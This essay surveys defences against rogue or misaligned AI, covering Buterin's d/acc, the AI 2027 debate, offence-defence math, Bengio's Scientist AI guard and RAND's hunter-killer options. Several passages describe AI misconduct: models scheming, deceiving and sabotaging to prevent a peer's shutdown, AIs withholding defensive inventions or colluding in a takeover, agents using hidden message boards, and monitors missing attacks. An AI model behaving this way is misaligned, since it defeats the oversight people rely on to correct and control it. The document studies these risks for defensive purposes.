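On hacking, Buterin accepted that a superhuman bug-finder would be dangerous while only the attacker had it. But he expected that once such tools were widely available, software makers would run them before each release and find the bugs first. He thought some bugs would remain, because human intentions are hard to specify or because makers of unimportant software would rather add features than remove bugs, but that neither reason applied to the systems that keep people alive. Part of his evidence was a decline in bug rates that he took from a survey by an AI research tool, which is weak support.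 He acknowledged being more optimistic than most security experts.

Buterin proposed countering AI persuasion by giving people AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He pointed to a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that scans messages on the user's phone. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent analyst to help. He thought it might be enough at first to equip politicians, civil servants and key company staff. But AI 2027 does not rely on irresistible arguments, and says its plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. A scam filter offers little protection against Agent-5 because its advice is nearly always excellent.

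### The authors' replies

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered Buterin almost line by line and conceded a good deal. He agreed that if a rival company with an aligned superintelligence prepared countermeasures, they could foil any particular weapon. He thought real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more time for defence. He also shared Buterin's worry about relying entirely on one dominant AI.

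But he didn't expect such a rival to exist. In his version of 2028, the leading companies and their AIs buy up, partner with or crush their competitors. Nearly all the inventions of 2029 therefore come from AIs working towards misaligned goals. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, added that if a defensive technology would block a takeover, these AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

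This largely answers the charge of inconsistency. Technology does advance in the race ending, but the AIs best able to build defences with it are the ones people need defending from. Buterin's second-strongest AI can help only if it is outside the coalition and loyal to somebody.

It also has to be close behind the leader. Kokotajlo feared that six months would be too far. He would have felt more hopeful with several American companies within three months of the leader, but he expected the alignment tax to delay a careful company by more than that. The researcher Tom Davidson thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because a takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

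Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that how much a lead matters depends on how AI capabilities grow. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and a sudden breakthrough could let one AI take over before the rest catch up. For example, when capability doubles every six months, an AI with a six-month lead is twice as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

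Davidson also doubted that an AI could hold back defensive inventions unnoticed. OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their fifty best ideas and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had left out a good idea, the staff would have reason to be suspicious and could train it not to withhold such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could fund plenty of showy defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop it. He expected that some employees would suspect the truth but wouldn't persuade enough colleagues. When Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, pressed him, Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

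Having more AI companies might not help either if their systems were all misaligned and joined forces. Finnveden thought this likely. Davidson objected that any one of the AIs could betray the others to humans for a reward. Humans can back a promise with laws and courts, while AIs plotting a coup have shown each other that they break rules. Finnveden answered that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and that once the AIs were capable enough, people couldn't judge which one was telling the truth.

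Even a defence that is technically possible may arrive late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of efforts to build superintelligence, asked where to find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots, and why nobody had built one beforehand. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) had already raised the related problem that Buterin left open which changes to markets would pay for defensive technology.

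In AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain faces more competition, with two strong rivals only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. That July, the team published its own recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and they spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to develop AI slowly and safely. These aims are close to Buterin's, but the plan depends on a treaty between rival powers, while a hospital can install air filters without one. Kokotajlo had already argued for international control in his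 2025 replies.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Even if both sides improve, one may benefit more than the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attacker and defender both spend more but the ratio of their spending stays the same. In their account, *k*, the units of defence needed to cancel one unit of attack, changes with the level of investment, whereas the inequality in the opening section treated it as fixed.

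When two small armies face each other across a long border, the attacker can concentrate its soldiers at a weak point and break through. As both armies grow, the attacker can at first make larger breakthroughs, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold the entire front without weak points. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

They found the same pattern in software. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's makers don't. If a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender independently finds *D*, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

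*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If an attacker and an equally capable defender each find one flaw in a program that has ten, the attacker will have 0.9 zero-days on average. That average rises to 2.5 if each side finds five flaws, falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and drops to zero if each finds all ten.

An attacker may need only one way in, so the chance of having at least one zero-day can matter more than the average number. Suppose each side finds each of the ten flaws with probability *p*. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is *p*(1 − *p*). The attacker's chance of having at least one such flaw is therefore

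1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (*p*) | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10% |

When *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the defender finds five times as many flaws but is less safe. It has to find 90 per cent of them to be as safe as it was at the start. This supports Buterin's view that software security ends up favouring defence, but it also means that defenders first face a more dangerous period, and a hostile AI could succeed by attacking then.

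The result depends on several assumptions, and changing them can reverse it:

- The two sides are equally good at finding flaws. If the attacker finds 99 per cent and the defender only half, the attacker's chance is 99.9 per cent. With the abilities swapped, it is 5 per cent.
- There are only ten flaws. With a thousand, even *p* = 0.99 leaves the attacker almost certain of finding a way in, and the defender needs about 0.9999 to bring the chance back down to 10 per cent. Developers who use AI to write far more code may also add flaws faster than anyone removes them.
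- Every flaw that the defender finds gets repaired. If one repair in ten never reaches a particular machine, the attacker's chance against that machine at *p* = 0.99 rises from 10 to 68 per cent. The later section on Project Glasswing gives real patching figures.
- The two sides search independently. If they use similar tools they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, and Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might have this effect.
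- One flaw is enough. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear site, exploited four zero-days. An attacker who needs four has a 22 per cent chance at *p* = 0.5, instead of 94 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the defender's AI is loyal. If the AI finds every flaw but hides one for its own use, the attacker is certain to have a way in, however good the AI is at finding bugs. Better bug-finding therefore doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection unless people can check the AI's work with another system that isn't colluding with it.

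### Where defence may not catch up

When both sides invest heavily, defence wins only if a fully protected point is safe and the defender can fully protect every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors fired in great numbers would get in one another's way. In a simple model where each interceptor destroys its target nine times in ten and every missile that gets through hits, more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten.

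They left pathogens to future work. Biology looks harder to saturate than software, because each unprotected person is a gap and can infect others. Buterin's measures suit this problem fairly well, since cleaner air works against many airborne germs at once and can stop an outbreak without protecting everyone completely. They do less against an attacker who releases a pathogen in many places and infects most victims directly. In that case, attack could continue to take fewer resources than defense for a long time.

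New kinds of weapon are even harder to assess. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) claim some ability to forecast the effects of having more of an existing weapon, but not the effects of having a new one. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance towards defence. Demski similarly argued that the superintelligence in AI 2027 would probably choose a better method of attack than any the scenario's critics had thought to rebut.

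Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general reason to doubt that defence can keep up. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, someone will eventually discover a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing individuals and states from using it. Bostrom imagined a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make. The first ones cost the United States more than 20 billion dollars in today's money, but nobody could have known in advance how much effort they would take. If a few people could have built one in a garage, no affordable shelter would have protected every city.

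Discussions of Bostrom's hypothesis often conclude that a single power must watch everyone. Buterin wants defenders to "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. He argued that a surveillance system would frighten rival states, and that a powerful AI could take it over and use it to attack. Kokotajlo agreed that armour is preferable where it exists, but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thought superintelligence was similar, and that the most powerful systems have to be aligned. If the hypothesis is true, d/acc can reduce the number of threats that require policing, but some threats will remain that no defensive technology can stop.

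Scholars of war also disagree about whether there is a balance to measure. Glaser and Kaufmann wrote *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* in reply to critics who said the idea had no agreed definition or measure. They defined the balance by comparing the cost of the forces needed to take territory with the cost of the forces defending it. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, still treated its existence as an open question. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offence–defence balance, which depends on the objective, the kind of conflict and the parties involved.

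This helps explain part of the dispute over AI 2027. Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's measures might prevent an instant, total defeat. But a country could secure its software and still be defeated by physical force. If France made its power grid impossible to hack, for example, it would still have to face robot armies built by the world's two largest economies.

### What people do in Buterin's picture

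In the race ending, leaders and managers only appear to be in charge, since AIs make the important decisions. Buterin gives people more to do. They decide whether their city buys security from one large contractor or combines local and open-source tools. They pay for filters and sensors, and they choose which AI runs on their own phones. Officials consult several AIs before deciding, as he says many already do. Governments negotiate limits on the most advanced hardware, and he insists that these limits must also apply to their armed forces.

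Machines would do most of the minute-by-minute work of finding bugs, reading genetic sequences and spotting manipulation. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom to act, and the risk of relying too heavily on AI. Somebody also has to keep building such technology. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* points out that the d/acc programme works only if engineers stick to its criteria and others keep rewarding them for it, perhaps for generations.

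People can keep this role without being as intelligent as their AI systems, but they need some way to notice when a system is lying. The obvious method is to compare the answers of several AIs, which is easier with many suppliers, as Buterin prefers. This works poorly if the systems share a flaw, and Demski warned that even thousands of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

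## Bengio's defence laboratories and Scientist AI: can the defender be trusted?

Comparing the answers of several AI systems exposes a dishonest one only if at least one of them is honest. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, first proposed institutions to build trustworthy AI defenders and later a technical design for one. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, supported strict regulation but expected that some countries would have weak rules, some companies and armies would cut corners, and criminals would ignore the law. He therefore argued that humanity needed a "Plan B" of building AI that could defend people against rogue systems smarter than humans.

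### A network of laboratories

Bengio wanted a group of democracies to fund independent non-profit laboratories whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. If one laboratory were far ahead of the others and lost control of its system, nothing could match it. If several laboratories had shared their progress, the rogue would face several loyal AIs at least as capable as itself. With five equal laboratories, for example, the other four would have four times the rogue's resources. By the inequality in the opening section, they could contain it as long as cancelling each unit of attack took fewer than four units of defence. This ignores the alignment tax.

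Spreading the work across countries also protects against one member ceasing to be a democracy, because the others would have comparable AI. Bengio expected faster research too, because groups that try different approaches can build on one another's results. But laboratories that reuse one another's work may copy its flaws, as Bostrom warned, and then the four loyal systems might fail along with the fifth.

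An umbrella organisation of the member countries would set safety standards, coordinate the laboratories and perhaps pool their computing power. Its rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. Governments would provide most of the money, but Bengio didn't want any one government in charge, because it might turn the AI on foreign rivals or domestic opponents. He rejected for-profit companies because investors would push for sales, and an AI that cannot act by itself is safer than an agent but has fewer commercial uses.

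The laboratories would keep their defensive methods and any advances in AI capability secret. Bengio assumed that people would build rogue AIs from the latest published research, so unpublished advances would give the defenders a head start. The laboratories would still share some safety methods with every country, and pass on safe by-products, such as medical applications, to universities and industry. The secrecy helps only if the laboratories are already ahead, and in 2026 the strongest models belong to companies. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the laboratories are building.

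Bengio compared a dictator to an AI that commits to one interpretation of its data, and a democracy to an AI that weighs every plausible interpretation before deciding. Under his technical proposal, the defender would decide in the second way.

### An AI that predicts but pursues no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, named the design Scientist AI. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would keep no memory between questions, so that it couldn't pursue a plan from one to the next.

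Developers train today's language models to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people approve of. Both steps can teach a model to pursue goals, since the writers had goals of their own and the people who judge the answers respond to flattery. Scientist AI would treat most text as a record of what somebody claimed. If a chief executive said that a chemical plant was safe, it would learn only that the executive said so. It would then weigh possible explanations for the statement, including that the plant is safe and that the executive wanted to reassure investors.

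Its developers must also never reward it for the effects of its answers. Suppose they rewarded a system whenever a bank failed as it had predicted. The prediction itself can frighten customers into withdrawing their money and cause the failure, so training could favour alarming predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires "consequence-invariant" training, which scores predictions against a fixed set of data and ignores what happens after anyone reads them. Users can also ask how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody saw the answer.

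Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with 40 million dollars from philanthropists. LawZero is a single organisation, much smaller than the network he had proposed. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that LawZero's models would give the probability that a response is correct instead of a definitive answer, and would serve as a guard on increasingly powerful agents.

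### How the guard decides

When an agent proposes an action, the guard considers every plausible meaning of its safety instructions and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If the probability is above a threshold, the guard blocks the action. The agent's owner can then fall back on a simpler system or ask a person to decide.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out a precise rule for this. They imagined a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote might overrule that member, so the rule uses the most pessimistic member's estimate, which can never be lower than the true risk. Listening to every pessimist would stop the committee from doing anything, so the rule leaves out theories that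 have become too implausible.

Let *w*₁, *w*₂, … be the probabilities of the theories given the evidence, from most to least likely. The guard keeps theory *n* if

*w*ₙ ≥ *α* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If *h*ᵢ is the probability of harm when theory *i* is true, and *C* is the highest acceptable risk, the guard blocks the action when

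the largest *h*ᵢ among the kept theories > *C*

Suppose that an agent running a hospital's computers asks to delete some old backups, and that *C* is 5 per cent.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if true | Kept at *α* = 0.05 | Kept at *α* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the backups | 90% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| An auditor may ask for them | 8% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
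| They hold the only intact copy of some patient records | 2% | 60% | No | Yes |

A guard that averaged over the theories would put the risk at 1.5 per cent and allow the deletion. The cautious rule also allows it when *α* is 0.05, because the worst remaining theory puts the risk at 3 per cent. When *α* is 0.01, the third theory counts too, so the guard blocks the deletion, and someone can then open a backup and look.

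Bengio and his co-authors proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the correct theory is kept at every step, as long as *α* is less than *δ* times the probability the system gave that theory before seeing any evidence. If that starting probability was one in a thousand and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, *α* has to be below 0.00005. The guard must then consider theories with probabilities of about one in twenty thousand, and almost any action looks dangerous under some theory that unlikely. The guarantee doesn't apply if the system never considered the correct theory.

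They tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. A player learns which levers pay well by pulling them, but the machine explodes if a payout is too large, so seeking reward also raises the risk of an explosion. Each of the 10,000 games lasted up to 25 pulls. With *α* near zero, the guard blocked almost everything, so the player rarely died but earned little. With *α* near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule performed much like simple averaging, sometimes a little better or worse. The mathematical guarantee therefore greatly reduced usefulness, even in a toy problem.

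Even a guard that knew the correct theory let many players die when *C* was 10 per cent. Taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵). To keep the total risk over 25 pulls to 1 per cent, the limit on each pull has to be about 0.04 per cent. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions, the limit on each action has to be about one in a million. Few estimates of real-world risk are that precise. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the system's outputs, but leave the details to future work.

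### What LawZero had shown by late 2026

The 2026 paper asks whether training could produce a predictor with hidden goals by accident. To bring about a serious harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in many separate answers, all in ways that supported the same plan. Random errors rarely line up like that, and the training never rewards them for doing so. The paper's theorem puts these two points together:

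probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *E* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors that fit the data about equally well, and *E* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *E* a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But nobody can calculate either number directly. Testers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none would not prove that it is small. The theorem gives conditions for safe training, but developers still need experiments to find out whether their training meets them.

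LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other because both come from honest prediction. It also says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse by people, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that contain the predictor. In July 2026, the experiments to test the argument's assumptions were still proposals. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate Scientist AI's core components.

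LawZero's research page lists no trial of a working guard. It describes an experiment in which existing language models detected and located changes that researchers had made to the models' internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers make similar changes during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise that it is being trained. If it could, its good behaviour during training would be weaker evidence of how it behaves afterwards.

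Until Scientist AI is ready, Bengio's team would adapt existing language models as guards. These models are not fully reliable, as the 2025 paper acknowledges, and they learned from human writing in the way the full design is meant to avoid.

### Outside attackers, clever agents and hurried companies

A guard can block only the actions that pass through it. A hospital can connect its own agents to one, but a criminal gang attacking the hospital won't connect its agents. Bengio and colleagues accept this limit in the 2025 paper. They write that treaties and regulations can't prevent every rogue AI, so people may need a superintelligent agent that is safe and can defend them. No such agent exists yet, and Scientist AI's role against outside attackers would be to help researchers find out whether anyone can build one, and how. Bengio and colleagues would rather not ask an ordinary agent for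 this help, because it might hide design flaws that served its own goals.

Blocking an output can also be more dangerous than allowing it. The 2026 safety argument measures how much an output raises the risk of harm compared with withholding it, and assumes that withholding is the cautious option. That is true when the output would delete backups, but it may be false during an attack, when a guard that delays an urgent repair leaves the intruder inside. The paper says such cases need a separate analysis, but they would make up most of a defensive agent's work.

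The guard might also be less capable than the agent it judges. Bengio and his co-authors reply that checking one proposed action is easier than testing an AI in every situation it might meet. They also argue that the guard's training has a single correct solution, so more computing power should bring the guard closer to that solution and make it safer. By contrast, they cite evidence that current models become more prone to deception as they grow. The extra computing power helps only if the guard's developers can afford to keep up with the agent's developers. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also say that ensuring an agent has not learned to exploit mistakes in the guard's estimates is an open problem.

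Checking takes time and money as well. A company that uses as much computing power for its guard as for its agents needs twice the resources of an unguarded rival to do the same work, an alignment tax of one half. Bengio's team thinks only global coordination can end this kind of race, and hopes countries will agree more readily if they can get most of AI's benefits safely. Bengio told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). In 2023 he had presented defensive AI as insurance against the failure of regulation, but companies under competitive pressure may not use his guard unless regulation succeeds.

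### Would defenders side with other AIs?

A capable, fast and widely used defender could still help the system it is supposed to stop. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that superintelligent systems would not inevitably join forces, as many people who worry about superintelligence assume they would. Like Davidson, he thought secret cooperation fragile because any participant can betray the others. Developers can make it more fragile by using many systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, restricting what the systems remember and say to one another, and rewarding them for finding faults in one another's work.

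Suppose ten AI reviewers examine a dangerous plan and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 11 per cent. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, that chance is 80 per cent. Drexler's safeguards therefore depend on real differences between the systems, and Demski doubted that having more companies would produce those differences.

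In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested what AI models do when another model faces shutdown. They found that leading models would scheme, deceive, steal data and commit sabotage to prevent the shutdown (Fortune, 2026). They called this behaviour "peer preservation". According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), nobody had told the models to protect one another, and doing so could conflict with their assigned tasks.

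One possible reason is that agents with overlapping goals gain by cooperating, as Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that September. By then, agents outside the laboratory had also coordinated. Those in the Hugging Face intrusion had adopted goals from one another, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered the discovery of a message board that OpenAI agents were using. The newsletter raised the concern that such channels make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals together.

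The Berkeley and Santa Cruz results don't refute Drexler, who claimed that people can prevent collusion, not that it never happens by default. But they show that assigning one language model to watch another is not enough to make it a trustworthy monitor. This is a problem for LawZero's interim guards, which would also be language models. If its training works as intended, the full Scientist AI should have no goals that another AI could share or bargain over. Bengio's team also suggests using a second copy to check the first when the stakes are high, which would catch occasional errors but not a flaw they share. The 2026 safety argument covers only a single predictor and leaves open what happens when several interact.

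### Loyal to whom?

An AI that never sides with other AIs can still help a few people seize power over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, makes this case. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI can do their work, that protection disappears. Better alignment increases the danger if it means only that the AI obeys whoever is in charge.

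The Forethought report describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A company's leaders could secretly make their models loyal to them, so that systems that seem to serve an army or a ministry would side with the company in a crisis. Since AI increasingly helps to build its successors, a model might pass such a loyalty on to later ones. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone else.

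Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and several institutions should have access to the most powerful capabilities so that each can check the others. A refusal rule makes the AI less obedient, and somebody has to decide in advance which orders are illegitimate. Illegitimate orders can be hard to identify during a constitutional crisis, when both sides say they are defending the law.

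Bengio's network would deal fairly well with exclusive access, since several countries would have comparable systems and the rules would forbid any of them from seeking dominance. It would be weaker against secret loyalties, because outsiders can't inspect research that the laboratories keep confidential. The network might also itself become an AI Leviathan, a protector too strong for anyone to resist.

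Scientist AI could help to prevent a coup, because its designers choose which harms it looks for. One example in the 2026 paper is a single actor holding more than a set level of economic, computing or political resources. A guard using that definition could block an agent from helping with a coup even if the agent's owner had ordered it to. However, the safety argument does not cover misuse by the people who run the system, and they control both the definition of harm and the threshold.

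The guard would estimate risks much faster than people can, but people would still decide what counts as harm, how much risk to accept and when to override a block. If a company's executives can change these settings alone, the guard protects the public only as long as they want it to. Bengio's umbrella organisation could require several member countries to approve any change, which would make it harder for one group to use the guard for its own purposes. This requirement would also slow legitimate changes, including those defenders need during an attack.

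## RAND's hunter-killer AI: attacking a rogue system that has already spread

A guard like Bengio's can't stop an AI that has copied itself onto computers the guard doesn't watch, so someone would have to go after the copies. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines how the United States might do this. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, told Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work or whether they would do as much harm as they prevented.

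Vermeer assumed a worst case in which the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, catastrophe is imminent, and the United States has no time to negotiate with other governments. He therefore considered only methods with global reach that one country could use at short notice: specialised AI, an internet shutdown and nuclear explosions in space. His doubts about these methods don't apply to a rogue AI in a few known buildings, where he thought cutting the power would probably be better.

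### Starving the rogue with digital vermin

Digital vermin are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, rewrite their own code to suit each new environment, and use up computing power that the rogue needs. Vermeer, who credits the concept to his colleague Edward Geist, compares them to a pest released into an ecosystem that another species is taking over. Existing malicious software does some of this. A fork bomb keeps starting new processes until a machine can do nothing else, and a cryptojacking program secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Vermin would spread like cryptojacking programs but do useless calculations instead of mining.

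The vermin would also take computing time from the computer's owner. Suppose a hospital server divides its time equally among 20 processes, ten run by the hospital and ten by the rogue. If vermin add 80 more, the rogue's share falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and so does the hospital's. The rogue can respond by starting more processes of its own or by deleting the vermin.

According to Vermeer, the vermin would need three things. First, they must be able to break into computers and stay there. He thinks this is a reasonable assumption, because a rogue that had spread worldwide would show that AI could do it. Second, the machines the rogue holds must still have flaws the vermin can exploit, but the rogue may have repaired them. Third, the vermin must adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue's counterattacks, and Vermeer doubts that they could do so against a sufficiently capable opponent.

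Ideally, they would also have a kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Without a switch, people could defeat the rogue and be left with self-modifying programs they can't easily remove. The switch might not remove every copy either, since some could lose it as they rewrote themselves.

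### Finding and deleting every copy

A hunter-killer AI would enter each computer where the rogue AI was running, contain or disable it, delete it, and move on to the next. In 2016, LeCun half-seriously suggested much the same idea, a narrow AI built only to destroy a malevolent one. Vermeer adds that a hunter-killer AI would need the skill to break in, the ability to beat an adaptive opponent, and either human control or effective alignment.

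He suspects that no system could meet both of the last two requirements. He classes the hunter as "tool AI", meaning a narrow system with little or no freedom to act by itself. But it would need much of that freedom to outwit an opponent on unfamiliar networks. A second AI could supervise the hunter, as in Bengio's design, but this might make it too slow or too cautious to win.

The hunter's main advantage would be computing power. Vermeer expects the rogue to have to gather it from scattered devices while fighting their defences, whereas a government could give the hunter whole data centres. By the opening section's inequality, if the controls halve the hunter's performance and finding a copy takes ten times the resources of hiding one, the hunter needs more than 20 times the rogue's resources. A government might manage that against a rogue running on hijacked laptops. However, *On the loose*,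 an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes research on "self-sovereign" AI that could buy its own computing power and move between providers, so a rogue of that kind could rent space in data centres too.

The hunter would also have to be extremely thorough. If it deleted 99.9 per cent of a million copies, a thousand would remain, and if those doubled every day, there would be a million again in ten days. People would have to close the security holes the rogue AI had used to spread, or keep the hunter running indefinitely.

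Tests of AI monitors suggest that detection can be hard. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave its monitor ten chances to spot each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed half of the attacks on all ten tries, and caught only eight of them every time. It was watching for misbehaviour by Anthropic's own AI, while a hunter would have to search other people's computers for a program that was trying to hide.

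A hunter could do harm by deleting the wrong files. If the rogue were a stolen copy of a popular commercial model, its files might be identical to the ones thousands of businesses use legitimately. The rogue might also capture a copy of the hunter and learn how it breaks into computers. Vermeer warns that people could also lose control of the hunter.

Even a much simpler program of this kind, the Welchia worm, caused trouble in 2003. It entered Windows computers through a flaw that another worm, Blaster, also used. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch, but it clogged networks with traffic as it searched for more computers. Unlike a rogue AI, Blaster could not adapt to the attack.

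### The alternatives

The United States could try to shut down the internet in several ways. It could make the largest network operators withdraw the routes that data follows, or disable the 13 root servers at the top of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run most of these servers. However, other computers keep copies of the directory that would last about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would still work. Vermeer points out that a shutdown would at best contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

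A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Because a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, an attack might wreck the power grid people depend on but leave many computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

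Vermeer thought AI tools were more likely to work than either alternative, but still highly speculative. He suggested using them first, then shutting down the internet to stop any remaining copies from spreading, with nuclear explosions as a last resort. The tools have to come before the shutdown because they need the internet too. He concluded that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus mainly on preventing such a crisis and on planning with other countries before one starts.

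### Does the defender need the attacker's abilities?

A hunter that can break into almost any computer would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is true of nearly any adequate defender. The defender would need broadly all the capabilities of an AI that threatens human survival to protect people from it indefinitely without crippling humanity. Given the same resources, the defender could do the same damage. It might need more or less skill than the attacker, and some extra skills such as tracking suspects.

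The post gives three reasons:

- Both sides need the same knowledge. A burglar and a locksmith both have to understand locks, and criminal hackers can become security professionals without learning a new subject.
- Both have to look for weak points. A defender can't wait to learn from an attack if the first one might be fatal.
- Even lopsided conflicts contain equal contests. An occupying army and a guerrilla force have different plans, but soldiers on both sides must be able to win a firefight.

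In his strategy-stealing argument, Christiano assumes that defenders' capabilities match their rivals' and asks how much influence they can then keep. The symmetry thesis explains why defenders would need such capabilities. If it is right, a weak AI cannot protect people from a strong one, and developers have to solve alignment before they can safely build the defence. The post describes the thesis as lightly argued and possibly too strong.

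It fails when one general measure can block many attacks. A defender can sometimes prove that a whole class of flaws is absent, instead of searching for a single flaw as an attacker must. The makers of seL4, the core of an operating system, used mathematical proof to rule out large classes of attack, which took different skills from breaking into it (see the discussion of the symmetry thesis). Buterin's air filters are another such measure.

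Control of the hardware is another exception, because switching off a data centre takes no hacking skill. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid licence. According to Axios, its researchers said that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to ensure they all had the mechanism. Agent Kill Switch, a related product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. Neither measure would stop a rogue already running on chips that need no licence and using stolen accounts. The symmetry argument is therefore strongest in the situation Vermeer chose, where the rogue runs on hardware its opponents don't control.

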